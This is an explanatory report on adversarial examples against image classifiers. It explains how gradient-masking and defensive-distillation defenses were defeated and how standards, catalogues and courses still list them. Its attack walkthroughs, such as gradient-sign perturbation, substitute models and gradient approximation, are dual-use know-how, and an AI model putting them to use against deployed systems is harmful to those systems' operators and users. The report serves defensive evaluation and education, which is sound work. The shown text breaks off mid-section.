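# Why security standards and certification courses keep teaching AI defenses already shown to fail

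## What are robustness defenses, and how do they reach a security syllabus?

A robustness defense is a technique for keeping a machine-learning model's answers correct when someone deliberately picks inputs to make it fail. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. It can be an image, sound recording, program or piece of text that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks, the kind of model behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Researchers then began publishing defenses, along with papers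 that broke them.

By 2018 researchers had broken gradient masking, which hides the information attackers use to find adversarial examples, and defensive distillation, which trains a second model on a first model's softened outputs. Some security catalogues and certification courses still list both, with varying amounts of warning. How much that matters depends on what "broken" means and what inclusion in a catalogue or course is supposed to guarantee.

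### One picture, slightly changed

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by a tiny fixed amount, some up and some down. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, then labelled the picture a gibbon. The two pictures look identical to a person. The shift was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, equivalent to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

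The whole trick lies in choosing which values go up and which go down, and for this the attacker uses a gradient. Every classifier of this kind has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that someone might adjust, giving how fast the loss rises or falls when that quantity moves a little. Engineers use it in training: they compute the slopes for the model's weights (its internal settings) and nudge the weights so that the loss falls. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, explain that an attacker runs the same calculation on the input instead. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker nudges the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the recipe in one line:

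x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one slope for each pixel value. Taking the sign keeps each slope's direction and drops its size, and ε sets how far every value moves. This is called the fast gradient sign method.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Take a simple model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so with an average weight of 0.01, a shift of 0.007 per value moves the sum by about 10. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so the attacker uses the gradient to choose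 the direction of each shift. Real networks are more complex than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their results fit this explanation. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with a larger shift of 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a stronger network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%.

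The method takes a single step and is designed for speed. Later attackers take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and trimming the result to keep the total change within its limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that this gave better results than the single step.

Real attackers don't always use optimization. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. A defense that only interferes with gradients does nothing against such attacks.

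### What the attacker knows, and when a defense has failed

No defense holds against an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could prove the claim wrong. The attacker might want to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware author, for example, only cares about malicious files passing as harmless. For images, the threat model usually limits how much the altered picture can differ from the original.

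A white-box attacker has the model's design and weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate black-box attackers who receive the model's scores for each possible answer from those who receive only the final answer. Scores help a great deal because an attacker can change an input slightly, record how the scores move, and estimate the gradient without the weights. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the target. This often works because different models tend to fail on the same adversarial examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

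Carlini and colleagues justify the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century: assume that the enemy knows how the system works. The assumption can still look unfair to the defender, since few companies publish their weights. The principle lets a defender keep a small secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system, but the defense method itself doesn't qualify. The assumption also has a practical basis, because a defense that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, while the reverse does not follow.

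An attack is static if it was fixed in advance, without regard to the defense under test. Examples include a file of altered images from an earlier paper and a list of prompts that once worked on another chatbot. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defense being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider a test against non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use, because existing attacks, even the best ones at their default settings, were developed against older defenses and may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. They also calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Random testing is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform against an adversary, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

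Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks of some sort. Often the defenders had reused an attack designed for a different defense. A paper's claim to have tested adaptive attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since much depends on who did the attacking and how hard they tried.

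Writers use "broken" loosely, so this report counts a defense as defeated only when an attacker who stays within the defense's stated threat model succeeds about as often as they would against the same model with no defense.

The condition about the threat model protects the defender. Suppose researchers claim their defense is robust to changes of at most 1.5 in L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel). Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack must stay within that limit to count as a break. A successful attack that uses some other kind of change is worth publishing, but the researchers never claimed to stop it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey for people building defenses, repeats the rule.

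Comparing a defense with an undefended model shows whether it is useless or merely disappointing. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to push accuracy to zero, but they report that most of the thirteen models fell to the accuracy of a baseline model, which means those defenses were defeated. The rest lost part of their claimed robustness and are more fairly called "weakened". Partial protection can be real. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, its error rate on fast-gradient-sign images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result is for a one-step attack and doesn't show how the network would perform against a stronger one, but a course could honestly teach the technique if it reported the result too. It is hard to see how a course could honestly teach a defense that leaves the attacker exactly as well off as before, except as one that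 failed.

### From research paper to practitioner

A defense starts as a paper with a new idea and some experiments. If a conference accepts it, a few expert reviewers have found it interesting and sound. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had passed this kind of review.

Hardly anyone can follow the literature directly. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024. Surveys therefore sort the field into types and summarize each one, and their readers see the summary. Surveys pass material on effectively this way. The panda picture, for example, reappears in *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

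Catalogue editors turn such material into reference lists of attacks and countermeasures. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains one called ATLAS, and volunteers from the software-security community maintain the OWASP AI Exchange. Following a catalogue is voluntary. Bodies of knowledge are similar references for teachers. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro wrote their guide for the UK's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, whose organisers invite anyone using it for education or course development to get in touch.

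Documents called standards vary widely in force. The weakest kind is the informative report. Vassilev and colleagues' report includes a notice that it creates no legal requirement and that NIST's guidance is voluntary. They wrote it to inform other standards and practice guides, so its influence is indirect. A voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does contain requirements, but they bind only organisations that choose to adopt it or whose customers require it by contract.

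In the European Union, a standard can acquire legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission first asks the recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard, and experts on their committees draft the text. The Commission then reviews the result against the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that complies with the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. Voluntary codes of practice under the Act do not give this presumption. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration*, limits the presumption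 to the requirements that the standard covers.

The standards process has so far produced little on robustness. The first standard in support of the Act, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the reference appeared in the Official Journal. Robustness and cybersecurity are separate items on the Commission's list of requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, that postpones the obligations for high-risk AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a companion document from the same committee that will explain how the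 standards fit together but will give no presumption of conformity. A defeated defense matters more in a harmonised standard than in a catalogue, because it could help a company show that it had obeyed the law.

Exam objectives, by comparison, are set privately. A certification body, an organisation that awards professional credentials, gathers practitioners to decide what the job involves and publishes an outline of the exam topics. The outline binds only candidates, though employers who require the credential give it some force in the job market. Training companies and textbook authors then write lessons to match the outline, because candidates pay to have each topic covered. Finally, a security engineer who has passed the exam recommends one of the techniques taught for an employer's model.

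A technique can skip stages, as when a course author takes a defense straight from an old survey. Only the researchers at the start need to run any attacks, and everyone after them can work from what others have written.

### What accreditation vouches for

Many security credentials advertise accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, audits the certification body. Its auditors check that the exam is based on an analysis of the job, that scoring is fair and consistent, that holders must renew their certificates, and that selling training does not influence who passes. In the EU, Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 provides the legal basis for accreditation, and in February 2026 the European Commission issued a decision on the harmonised standards that support it.

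Accreditation covers how the certification body builds and runs its exam. The auditors do not rerun experiments on the techniques in the syllabus. A credential can therefore be properly accredited while its syllabus contains a defense already shown to fail, if the practitioners consulted thought the topic was part of the job.

The word "certified" is also confusing because it applies to people, organisations and models. A certified person has passed an exam, and a certified organisation has satisfied an auditor that its procedures meet a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Neither implies that the models they run have certified robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee about a model's outputs. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe the most popular way of getting this guarantee, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy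 copy and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, one can calculate a radius around the input within which, with high probability, no alteration will change the result. The method requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues add that the guarantee typically covers only a subset of the inputs tested.

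## How were gradient masking and defensive distillation defeated?

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned a technique for shrinking models into a defense. In ordinary distillation, engineers train a small network to copy a large one, so that the copy can run on a phone. Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size and hoped the copying would make the second one harder to fool.

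The method works on the last step of a classifier, the softmax. Before this step the network has computed a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. If there are two possible answers with logits of 5 and 0, they get 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51% and 49% at T = 100. Defensive distillation then goes as follows:

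1. Train a first network, the teacher, on ordinary labelled pictures at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training picture and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A picture with the plain label "7" might now have the label "60% a 7, 40% a 1".
3. Train a second network of the same design, the student, on the same pictures with the soft labels, at the same high temperature.
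4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the student into service.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, so a student trained on them should fit the training pictures less tightly and respond more smoothly to small changes. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every slope an attacker could use. The defense needed no change to the network's design and didn't slow it down in use.

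In their tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of their own attack, which alters only a few pixels, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. They found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and attributed the improvement to this. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

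### Where the gradient went

The gradients did shrink, but rounding caused this. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. With two possible answers and the correct one ahead by a gap of g, the slope of the loss with respect to g has size 1/(1 + e^g). For a gap of 5, that is about 0.007, which is small but usable.

Now suppose the network is trained at T = 100. The softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network needs logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. Training pushes it to produce them, and the gap of 5 becomes a gap of 500. This makes no difference while T stays at 100. When T returns to 1, the softmax uses the full gap of 500 and the slope drops to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use can't represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope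 to zero. Each pixel now moves the gap 100 times as fast as before, but that increase is far too small to make up for the drop in slope.

An attacker who computes which way to move the pixels therefore gets a list of zeros. But dividing every logit by the same number never changes which one is largest, so the student gives any picture the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100 and has exactly the same adversarial examples at both settings. An attacker with the weights can divide the logits by 100, recover the slope of 0.007 and use it to find those examples. The original calculation did not show this because it held the logits fixed while the temperature rose.

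Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made this repair to Papernot's attack about eight months after the defense appeared. To check the explanation, they first added up the sizes of the logits for each image. The total averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. They then divided the logits by T and made two smaller changes to the attack. It made the distilled network give the wrong answer they chose on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. These results show no sign that distillation protects a network, but they don't show that it makes one weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

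The two researchers' longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, removed the doubt about the comparison. Its three new attacks succeeded on 100% of images against both distilled and ordinary networks, though the distilled networks required slightly larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.33 to 0.60, on a scale where switching one greyscale pixel from black to white counts as 1.0. With the older attack, success had fallen from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so raising the temperature seemed to strengthen the defense. With the new L2 attack, temperature had almost no relationship to the distance to an adversarial example (correlation −0.05).

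The same paper reports a second break that uses no gradients from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, adjusting each one until the network was very confident in its wrong answer. At a high enough confidence setting, all of them also fooled the distilled network. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The defense was still broken, since other attacks succeeded every time, but the result shows that a weak attack can fail for reasons nobody understands.

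Papernot, the lead inventor of defensive distillation, was also the first author of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which describes another way around the defense and names the wider family of techniques "gradient masking". The attacker trains a substitute network only on the labels that the target returns, then runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute. The method failed when aimed directly at a distilled network, but it worked through a substitute at each temperature tested (5, 10 and 100), because the substitute had not been distilled and its gradients were intact. The same approach fooled image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94% of altered images after 800 queries.

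### Three ways to hide a gradient

Distillation was one example of a common mistake. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) sorted defenses whose design necessarily degrades the gradient into three types and showed how to get around each.

*Shattered gradients* occur when some step of the calculation has no slope, or a misleading one. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the digits unchanged, but occasionally flips one. The attacker runs the defended model forwards as it is, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes backwards. If the step cleans up the picture, by JPEG compression for instance, the attacker can calculate the slopes as if it did nothing. Defenders can't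 easily prevent this, because a clean-up step has to leave ordinary pictures recognisable or the classifier's accuracy suffers, and a step that changes little is easy to approximate.

*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness in the defense, which might resize each picture by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network. A slope calculated on one run can then be wrong for the next, so the attacker calculates the slope over many random draws and follows the average. This works because the defended model must still classify an ordinary picture correctly on almost every draw, so the draws have a lot in common. The designers of one such defense, which resized and padded pictures at random, had dismissed an attack over a wide range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues'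 averaging attack reduced that to 0%.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* arise in very long calculations. The slope of a chain of steps is the product of the slopes of the individual steps, and a hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to less than 10⁻³⁰. Some defenses create such a chain by repeatedly adjusting the picture towards something more typical before classifying it. The attacker can search only among pictures that the adjustment would leave unchanged, which avoids calculating a slope through the long chain, or can use the smooth stand-in again.

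In all three cases the defender left the errors in place and only made them harder to find by one particular method. Athalye and colleagues do not count a model as more robust if the only added difficulty is computing time, such as an attack taking ten seconds instead of one. One could argue that making attacks harder still has some value, as it does with locks. Their position seems right when the attacker can search at leisure on a private copy of the model. It is less clearly right when the attacker must query a live service and risks detection, though substitute networks remove much of the defender's advantage there.

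To find out how common the problem was, the researchers examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine. Seven of the nine relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model. The table shows how often each model was still right under attack. ImageNet is a much harder set of photographs in a thousand categories.

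| Technique | What it does | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
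| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and border at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Does the same with a different image generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made on an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

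The rows are not strictly comparable, because the image sets and the permitted changes differ. Local intrinsic dimensionality was offered as a way to characterise adversarial examples, and its designers said they didn't intend it as a defense. Defense-GAN's 55% was partly luck. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that a perfect version of its clean-up step would leave unchanged, but the real version's imperfections altered enough of them to spoil the attack.

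Several of the designers had also combined their technique with adversarial training, and masking could make that training less effective. The original paper on thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under attack when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself. Because the encoding kept stronger attacks from working, the designers had trained the model against a weak one, and it learned to resist only that attack.

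Anyone testing a defense can look for symptoms of masking. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a single-step attack beats a many-step one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient does not;
- a larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

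Each of these results should be impossible if the attack is working properly. The distilled network showed the second symptom when the attack using the substitute succeeded and the direct attack failed. Some of this checking is now automatic. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that runs a screening step before the main evaluation, with an adjustable threshold for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results.

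### Detectors, and thirteen later defenses

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first didn't know that a detector was present, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew the method but not the trained detector's settings.

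Six of the ten detectors performed significantly worse than believed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image sets. The attacks combined fooling the classifier and evading the detector in one loss, then followed its gradient as usual.

One detector's success depended heavily on whether the attacker knew about it. The detector was a network trained with an additional class for adversarial examples, and on MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the combined network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than before. A company that expects only careless attackers might still find such a detector useful, at least for digits. On CIFAR-10, it had to reject 40% of genuine pictures to catch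 70% of adversarial ones.

The best of the ten detectors ran each input through the network many times with random units switched off, and flagged inputs on which the answers varied. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times as large to evade it, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one not completely broken.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses, which they had chosen for variety. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and when two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team included only one. Their success against all thirteen therefore shows that the failures were not confined to one bad idea, though it is not an estimate of the failure rate for all defenses of the period. The team reported on every defense it initially selected and contacted all the designers beforehand. All but one group replied,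 and those who did acknowledged that the attacks worked.

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose, two years after Athalye and colleagues' paper. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input makes the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 random small changes to each picture, and their attack cut accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

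Another defense was a detector that compared the network's logits for a picture with those for noisy copies of it, on the theory that noise disrupts adversarial examples more than genuine pictures. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. The attackers reduced the detection rate to zero by picking a genuine picture from another class and adjusting their own picture until its logits matched, both with and without noise.

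According to Tramèr and colleagues, the tools needed to break these defenses were already well known, and their own attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. The defenders had not looked carefully at which part of their system was responsible for blocking attacks and how to target it. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and the team concludes that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. They leave open the possibility that some version of a few of the underlying ideas might still help.

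### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training is the main exception in the ICLR study. The modern form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a contest between two players:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as moving each pixel value by at most 8/255. In the inner part, the attacker finds the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights θ that keep this worst-case loss small on average over pictures x with labels y. In practice, the engineer attacks each batch of training pictures with projected gradient descent, the many-step attack described earlier, and trains the network to label the altered pictures correctly. The engineer then repeats the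 process with fresh attacks on the updated network.

Adversarial training differs from masking because it depends on working gradients. If they stopped leading to adversarial examples, the network would have nothing to learn from. The training changes the model's answers near each picture, so an attacker can follow the gradient properly and still often find no error within the limit. Athalye and colleagues confirmed this when they attacked the adversarially trained model. They found none of the five symptoms, and their attacks succeeded about as often as the model's designers had already reported.

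How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training, which a syllabus listing "adversarial training" may not specify. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* compares two MNIST networks, both trained with the fast gradient sign method but with different limits on the change to each image. Against the network trained on changes of up to 0.15, direct attacks of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time and attacks built on a substitute model succeeded 38.54% of the time, so the network was partly masking its gradients. Against the network trained on changes of up to 0.3, the same attacks succeeded 0.91% and 1.31% of the time.

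The method's guarantee is limited. A proof that the inner maximum is small for a given picture would show that no permitted change could fool the network on it, but gradient descent only finds a large loss and can't show that no larger one exists. Mądry and colleagues offer experimental evidence instead. They restarted the attack on individual pictures from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. Their networks kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10. The guarantee also covers only changes in the set S. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained against small changes to every pixel has limited resistance to other kinds of changes.

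### What randomised smoothing proves

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input, as the failed random defenses did, but its protection does not depend on confusing the attacker. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a result about the majority vote over noisy copies of the input that holds whatever method the attacker uses to search for an adversarial example.

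Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the classifier gives the winning answer on a share p_A of noisy copies, and no other answer gets more than p_B. Then the vote cannot change for any alteration with L2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises it to 1.16.

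The proof uses the fact that a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noise only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so only a limited share of the votes can switch sides. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and showed that even then the winner keeps its majority up to the distance R. They also proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius. The proof assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, so it works for networks of any size.

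The guarantee applies only to changes measured by L2 distance. Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the software estimates them from many samples, and the certificate holds with a high probability that the user chooses. The radii are also small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. At a radius of 3.0, they could guarantee 12%, with a classifier that was right on 44% of unaltered pictures. An attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 could change a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each, or a single pixel completely. A cleverer attack can't lower the guaranteed percentages, and none of the other defenses in this section offers that assurance.

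### How robust image classifiers are now

The standard leaderboard is RobustBench, which tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on it, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under attack when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' model scored about 47% under essentially the same limit in 2018, so robustness has improved, but slowly. AutoAttack still makes the best model misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right, and these images are only 32 pixels wide.

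Scores are lower on harder tasks. The listed models' average accuracy under attack is 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 32.12% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. On ImageNet it is 46.69%, but the limit on how much the attack can change an image is half as large. These scores are upper limits on robustness, because AutoAttack is a static test that isn't tailored to each defense. It is less likely to miss a weakness in adversarially trained models than in defenses that mask gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues' experience is a reason not to treat 75.28% as a guarantee.

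Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Bunzel complains that papers on defenses rarely include the size of the loss. The best robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points behind the best undefended one, which scores 99.5%, partly because the networks differ in design. When Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 model with an undefended network of the same or a closely related design, the average loss was 7.59 points, and on CIFAR-100 it was 17.47. A company that rarely faces deliberate attacks might reasonably decide that the added robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

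## What do standards and reference catalogues say about the defeated defenses?

Researchers had published the main attacks on gradient masking and defensive distillation by 2018. The texts compared here all date from 2021 or later, so they could have taken those results into account. Each text could leave a defense out, report its defeat, list it with a weak caveat, or recommend it without a caveat. A caveat counts as weak if a reader could finish the entry believing that the defense still gives useful protection against an attacker who knows about it.

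The comparison covers the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues, the CyBOK guide by Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), a survey from one of the EU's recognised standards bodies. It also covers two catalogues, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) and OWASP's *Input threats*, the OWASP AI Exchange chapter on adversarial examples. *ATLAS* appears twice because MITRE reworded the relevant entry in July 2026.

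| Document | Edition | Gradient masking | Defensive distillation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | NIST AI 100-2e2025, March 2025 | Reported as defeated | Absent | An attack "was shown to bypass several proposed defenses based on gradient masking" |
| Cavallaro and De Cristofaro | Issue 1.0.0, July 2023 | Absent | Absent | Defending "always requires reasoning about adaptive attackers" |
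| ETSI | GR SAI 005 V1.1.1, March 2021 | Weak caveat | Weak caveat | Masking is "much less effective against gradient-based attacks"; distillation is "less effective against adaptive attackers" |
| OWASP | Online text, November 2026 | Weak caveat | Weak caveat | Masking has "potential ineffectiveness against all types of attacks"; for distillation, "security concerns have arisen" |
| MITRE | Late 2024 | Absent | Recommended without caveat, if that is what the term meant | "adversarial training or network distillation" |
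| MITRE | Version 2026.07 | Absent | Recommended without caveat | "defensive distillation, and certified robustness methods" |

None of these documents is binding. ETSI's report, unlike its standards, is a technical survey and sets no requirements.

### Gradient masking

Vassilev and colleagues give the plainest account. Their section on defending against adversarial examples begins with the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner got past, the gradient-masking defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke, and the thirteen later defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, before it names three classes of defense that have held up. An engineer who chooses defenses from this section will therefore not choose gradient masking.

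ETSI lists gradient masking under "model hardening", next to adversarial training. Its entry covers defenses that break up or randomise the gradient, which attackers can get past, according to the entry, by approximating or averaging the gradient. A careful reader will understand that masking has failed, but the entry's phrase "much less effective" is mild, given that Athalye and colleagues completely defeated most of these defenses.

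One reason ETSI gives for listing defenses that adaptive attackers can break is that adaptive attacks take more effort and are therefore less likely in practice, so a breakable defense may be good enough for some uses. This is often true in security, but it is a weak argument for gradient masking, which has no effect on attackers who work without gradients. Gradient masking stops only attackers who can run a gradient attack but don't look up a published workaround, and they are probably a small group.

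The OWASP AI Exchange treats masking differently in different entries. Under "evasion-robust model", OWASP lists gradient masking as one way to address robustness problems. The warning about "potential ineffectiveness against all types of attacks" could mean that masking misses some attacks or that it stops none. OWASP also wrongly describes adversarial training as a method of gradient masking, although adversarial training depends on working gradients. OWASP then suggests that breaking up the gradient with quantization (rounding values to a few levels) may help. Athalye and colleagues showed how to get around this shattered-gradient technique in a paper that is in the entry's reference list.

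In the same entry, OWASP suggests that "combining gradient masking with ensembles may result in better robustness". An ensemble is a group of models that decide together. Elsewhere in the chapter, OWASP cites a 2017 paper by He and colleagues whose title says that ensembles of weak defenses are not strong. OWASP also names k-Winners-Take-All as a commonly used method but adds that it is still prone to attack by "highly determined threat actors". K-Winners-Take-All is one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented.

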